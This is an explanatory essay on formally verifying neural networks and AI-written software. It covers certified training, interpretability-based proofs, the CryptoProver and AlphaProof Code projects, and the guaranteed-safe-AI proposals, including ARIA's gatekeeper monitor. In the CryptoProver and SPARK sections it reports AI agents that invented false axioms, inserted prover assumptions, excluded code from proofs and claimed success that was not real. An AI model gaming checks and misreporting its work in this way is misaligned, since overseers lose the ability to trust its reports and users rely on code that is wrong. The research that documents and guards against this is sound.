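The extra terms sum to zero at all nine levels. At 3.25 they subtract 2, so N′ lowers that level to 2.25 and breaks the requirement. The same table fits the samples from both networks, but it simulates only N. A finer grid would catch this spike but could miss a narrower one. To rule out spikes of any width, a verifier has to answer a query about the network for each region.

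The same problem arises when researchers extract an automaton from a recurrent network. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) used an algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question: whether the network accepts a particular string, and whether the current automaton agrees with the network on *all* strings. The first is easy to answer by running the network. For the second, they compared the automaton with a rough partition of the network's internal states, and made the partition finer when the comparison failed. One of their networks had classified its training and test strings perfectly, but the extraction soon found short strings that it got wrong. Extraction is therefore a good way to find counterexamples, but if it ends without finding one, the automaton may still differ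 from the network.

### Running the small model instead

If the small model runs in place of the network, there is no need to prove that the two match. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trains a network to play a game or control a machine, then trains a *decision tree*, a set of nested if-then tests, to imitate it. The tree's training concentrates on situations where a wrong action would do the most harm. One resulting tree provably never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong, and another provably keeps a pole balanced on a cart.

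For the tank, a tree with three outcomes could be "below 4, raise the level by 1; above 6, lower it by 1; otherwise do nothing". A verifier can check this tree using the same three regions. The tree keeps the level between 3 and 7, but it leaves a level of 5.9 unchanged, whereas N would have moved it to 5. The loss in performance is small here but can be larger on harder tasks. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues avoid some of this loss in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They keep the network running and use, as its shield, a verified program that imitates the network.

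This works when the inputs are a few meaningful quantities. Bastani and colleagues also proved a robustness property of a tree for Atari Pong, but that tree received the positions of the ball and paddles, not the pixels. A tree that tests individual pixels would be no easier to read than a network, and there would still be no requirement to check a pedestrian detector against.

### Training towards a bound

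Another option is to keep the network and include the requirement in its training. Manganaris and colleagues describe *signal temporal logic*, which extends LTL with real numbers and time limits and also measures how well a run satisfies a formula. For the tank, the measure is the smallest distance between the level and either limit during the run, counted as negative when the level is outside the limits. The run 5.0, 5.8, 6.6, 6.1 scores 0.4, because 6.6 is 0.4 below the upper limit, and the run 5.0, 6.2, 7.1 scores −0.1, because 7.1 is 0.1 above it. Training can raise these scores, but it uses only sampled runs, so a high score doesn't prove that the network will meet the requirement on every run.

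*Certified training* replaces the samples with bounds that cover a whole set of inputs. At each training step, the program propagates the set through the network as a verifier would and calculates the worst error the bounds allow. It then adjusts the weights to reduce both that error and the ordinary one. The resulting network has bounds tight enough for a verifier to use.

Loose bounds can push training in the wrong direction. Suppose the tank's controller is k(5 − x), and training chooses k between 0 and ½. The best choice is ½, which takes levels from 3 to 7 to between 4 and 6. But interval arithmetic treats x and k(5 − x) as independent, so its range for the next level is

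3 − 2k to 7 + 2k.

With k = ½ the range is 2 to 8, and only k = 0 keeps it within the limits. Training on this bound alone would therefore produce a controller that never acts, which would be useless because it is provably safe only while nobody draws water. Simplifying the sum to (1 − k)x + 5k before computing the bound removes the problem here. In deep networks, however, tighter bounds are often harder to optimise, and simple intervals have remained surprisingly competitive.

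Practical methods mix the two aims. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024) take a weighted combination of the worst error an attack finds and the worst error that interval bounds can't rule out, and adjust the weights. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, where networks trained only for accuracy get more than 95% of the test pictures right. Their networks certified for changes of up to 2/255 per number got about 80% right and were provably robust on about 63%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures were about 53% and 35%.

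In the 2026 certified-training benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the network for small photographs did slightly better on both counts at a perturbation size of 2/255, but it still gave up more than ten percentage points of accuracy for robustness to changes few people would notice. The loss of accuracy may be smaller in control problems with few inputs, where training on sets of states made one robot-navigation network much faster to verify.

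Certified training makes a known requirement easier to prove. For images, the requirement is usually local robustness, which a network can satisfy even when its classification is wrong.

### A proof from an explanation

The first max network was easy to prove correct because we knew what each of its neurons was for. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain trained networks in the same way. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues turned such explanations into proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

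The experiments used 151 very small transformers, each with a single attention layer, trained to return the largest number in a short list. In the main case, the list has four numbers, each with 64 possible values, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Testing a model on all of them proves its accuracy, which is about 99.9%, but each number added to the list multiplies the work by 64.

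According to the explanation of these networks, attention gives most of its weight to the largest number, and the later part of the network copies that number to the output. A shorter proof can cover many lists at once by calculating the least weight the largest number could get and the most the other numbers could disturb the output. With one such proof, Gross and colleagues guaranteed an accuracy of about 95% with thousands of times less computation. Even shorter proofs replaced the tables of weights with simpler approximations, and the guarantee fell to about 80% or less.

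The guarantee falls because no explanation fits the weights exactly. A short proof can't include a separate check of each weight's slight deviation from the pattern, so it has to allow for the case where all the deviations push the output in the worst direction at once. In the real network, most of them cancel. The interval calculation for the second max network was too loose for the same reason. Gross and colleagues consider these accumulating errors a key obstacle.

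*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, a task with 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. The proofs ran about three times faster than trying every input, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier papers had given no useful guarantee, so building a proof from an explanation is a strict test of whether the explanation is complete.

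These guarantees are still weak for safety. They concern average accuracy, and 95% accuracy allows a mistake on any particular input. Both tasks also have an exact definition of the right answer, which pedestrian detection lacks. Both are also tiny, whereas a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁰ possible four-token inputs.

### Proofs of code that an AI wrote

Developers can also use a learned component to write software instead of including it in the product. An AI system writes an ordinary program and a proof about it, a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof, and only the program goes into the product. The guarantee then doesn't depend on the AI system's weights. This approach has produced the largest results of 2026.

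Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, verified existing code this way. Curve25519-dalek is a library, written in Rust, for the arithmetic behind some encryption keys, and the messaging app Signal uses it. People supplied the contracts for the library's public functions and a set of trusted mathematical facts. The researchers' system, CryptoProver, had an AI agent write all the intermediate statements and proofs, and left the executable code unchanged. A verifier called Verus checked the result. They ran the task three times:

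| Set-up | Time | Recorded cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoProver with Claude Fable 5 | 11.4 hours | $467 | 2,031 checks passed, no errors |
| CryptoProver with Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.3 hours | $857 | 2,114 checks passed, no errors |
| Claude Fable 5 without CryptoProver | 7.4 hours | $1,117 | the agent claimed success, but at least seven errors remained |

CryptoProver's main contribution is a set of eight automatic checks on the agent's actions. An earlier version put most of its rules in the prompt. The agent then reported that it had proved 97.1% of the library, but an audit found 11 proofs that relied on *axioms*, statements the verifier accepts without proof, which the agent had made up. Ten of these axioms were false for some inputs. One was that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. Five more proofs had broken other parts of the library. Software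 had enforced only one rule, that the specification must not change, and that rule held in all 451 rounds. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45.

A team of three took five months to verify the library the first time. Sun and colleagues point out that this can't be compared fairly with CryptoProver's 11.4 hours, because the five months are calendar time and CryptoProver started with the contracts, the trusted facts and the order of the proofs. They also chose a favourable library and tuned the system on it, and two of them work for &Truth, a company that develops such tools. Inc. Russia reported the result as a verification of Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500, but the proof covers only the library's arithmetic, not the protocol or leaks through running time.

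Other projects report similar savings. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that its AI-written proofs cost a few dollars per line of Rust, with large differences between algorithms and models. Lean FRO (2026), which develops the proof assistant and programming language Lean, describes a proof about part of the compiler for the Move programming language that took 27 working days with AI help, against an estimated five to six months without. According to *CompCert4Lean* (2026), parallel coding agents produced a Lean version of CompCert in six weeks, though porting a proof is easier than finding one because the original already contains the invariants. Not every attempt succeeds. *KVerus* (2026), a system for Rust projects with many interdependent files, completed 51.0% of its benchmark tasks.

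### What was proved about Signal

In November 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a larger project on libsignal, the code that implements Signal's protocol. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts and several AI models turned the security goals into formal specifications, and that the experts reviewed every specification. Agents based on DeepMind's Gemini models then wrote the proofs in Lean. The whole process took four weeks.

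They proved properties of the compiled program for ARM processors, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the result as it could for seL4's original proof. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, about 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the cryptographic reasoning, and another 5.3 million connect it to the program's individual machine instructions. The agents marked about 1% of the code for people to check.

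To test the method, the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of the program. Both times, the system proved the altered program insecure. This is good evidence that the specifications aren't vacuous, though the sample is small and both bugs were already known. Fonseca and colleagues used a similar check, disabling code to see whether a proof still passed.

Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the theorems cover how two people first establish a shared key and how the app keeps changing keys afterwards, but take the low-level cryptographic operations as assumptions. Tom's Hardware therefore goes too far in calling the proof "complete". The theorems also depend on about 26,000 lines that describe the specifications and the machine, and if those are wrong, the proof may be worthless. These lines are less than half a per cent of the whole, but three times as long as seL4's C code. According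 to UA.News' *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol*, the researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they covered, and Google has not disclosed the cost.

DeepMind's researchers say most of their effort went into specifications. Their main lesson is that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

### When the specification comes from the same author

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) shows how a prover can accept code whose specification is wrong or missing. Philipp had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a version of the language Ada made for verification. He directed the agents and reviewed their work but wrote no code or proofs. The prover discharged 49,280 proof obligations, including 5,039 for a component that a person had written. For hash functions and two other kinds of cryptographic operation, it proved that the code computes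 the right result. For most of the rest, including every network protocol, it proved only that the code never crashes from errors such as overflow or out-of-bounds array access.

One of those protocols was SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. Its standard derives each encryption key by hashing four items in a fixed order:

HASH(K, H, X, session identifier)

The agent's program swapped H and X but passed every proof obligation, because none of them specified the order. The opening exchange with another computer also worked, since it doesn't use these keys. The error appeared only when the program sent its first encrypted packet to OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation.

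From a single comparison, Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less labour than comparable work by hand. In one early case, the agent inserted commands that tell the prover to assume a fact, then reported success. After he forbade this, it excluded some code from the proof. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) found the same pattern in Verus, where assumptions hid weakened specifications from anyone who checked only for the word "verified".

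A person has to catch mistakes of this kind by reading the statement. In *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026), agents wrote formal definitions of protocols that let two people, Alice and Bob, agree on a secret key. An early version defined the key as a hash of Alice's string and Bob's string together. Neither has both strings, so neither could compute the key. A reviewer noticed the mistake, which Lean could not detect because it only checks that theorems follow from the definitions.

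According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who both worked on the seL4 proof and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that AI-generated specifications can give developers a false sense of security. This is because such specifications lose the redundancy that Fonseca and colleagues credited for the lack of protocol bugs in verified systems. If one model misreads a standard and writes both the code and the specification from that misreading, the two are likely to contain matching mistakes. *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* (Soni, October 2026) reported that Harmonic's model Aristotle had rebuilt part of a fusion reactor's control software from one research paper and a 254-word prompt. Anyone relying on such a program would need to know which properties the model proved and who chose them.

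Having an AI system write the program works best where people can already state what they want, as with a cipher or a compiler. For a tank, the AI system can write the old threshold controller and prove an invariant, and no neural network needs to run. It can't do the same for a pedestrian detector, because the checker has no definition of a pedestrian to compare the program with.

### A world model for everything else

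*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part framework for proofs about AI systems that act in the world at large. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces an independently checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification in that model. Seshia is a co-author, and the world model and safety specification correspond to E and Φ on a much larger scale.

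In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that proofs are the only path to controllable general AI. No system, however intelligent, can do what a correct proof rules out. Finding a proof may require a powerful AI, but a small, simple program can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro would also use AI to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code with a proof, and build hardware that runs only code that has one.

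The first part of this argument has held up well. CryptoProver and AlphaProof Code rely on a checker in this way. In a separate public project, Signal Shot, Tegmark's foundation is working with Signal and Lean FRO to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust code. Extraction has less support. The best compact proofs concern networks that find a maximum or combine permutations.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects to extending proofs from programs to the physical world. He argues that a proof concerns symbols and applies to the world only as far as the model matches it. The threats that worry people most, such as an engineered disease, involve human bodies and societies, which nobody has modelled in the necessary detail. Better AI wouldn't solve this soon, because a prediction also needs measurements of the starting state, and nobody can measure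 a body cell by cell. A proof also can't show that the machine in front of an inspector is the one it describes, so someone would have to keep examining the hardware.

The proponents reply that they never meant a guarantee without assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a world model to be uncertain, to include more behaviour than can occur, and to bound the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. Nora Ammann, another co-author, gave critics a similar answer in 2025. An engineer can keep the water level in a tank between 3 and 7 using a bound on the outflow, without predicting the movement of every molecule. The AI system can also be confined to tasks for which a good model exists, with a monitor that switches to a safe fallback when observations depart from the model.

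This is a good reply for tanks, power grids and perhaps drug doses, but a much weaker one for an AI system that talks to people or runs a laboratory. If the model of the environment allows too much, as with the cars that may swerve at any moment, the proof becomes impossible. If it allows too little, the proof doesn't apply to the real world. Processors are a favourable case because manufacturers build them to follow a manual, yet DeepMind's team still spent most of its effort deciding what to prove. There is no such manual for the human body, which the vancomycin proof modelled as a single volume of blood.

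The largest test of the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency for speculative research. Dalrymple designed it around a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that would check another system's actions against a world model and a specification. Applications would include balancing an electricity grid. In late 2025 ARIA shifted the programme's emphasis from developing specialised AI to developing mathematical tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, because general-purpose AI systems were already improving quickly at writing proofs.
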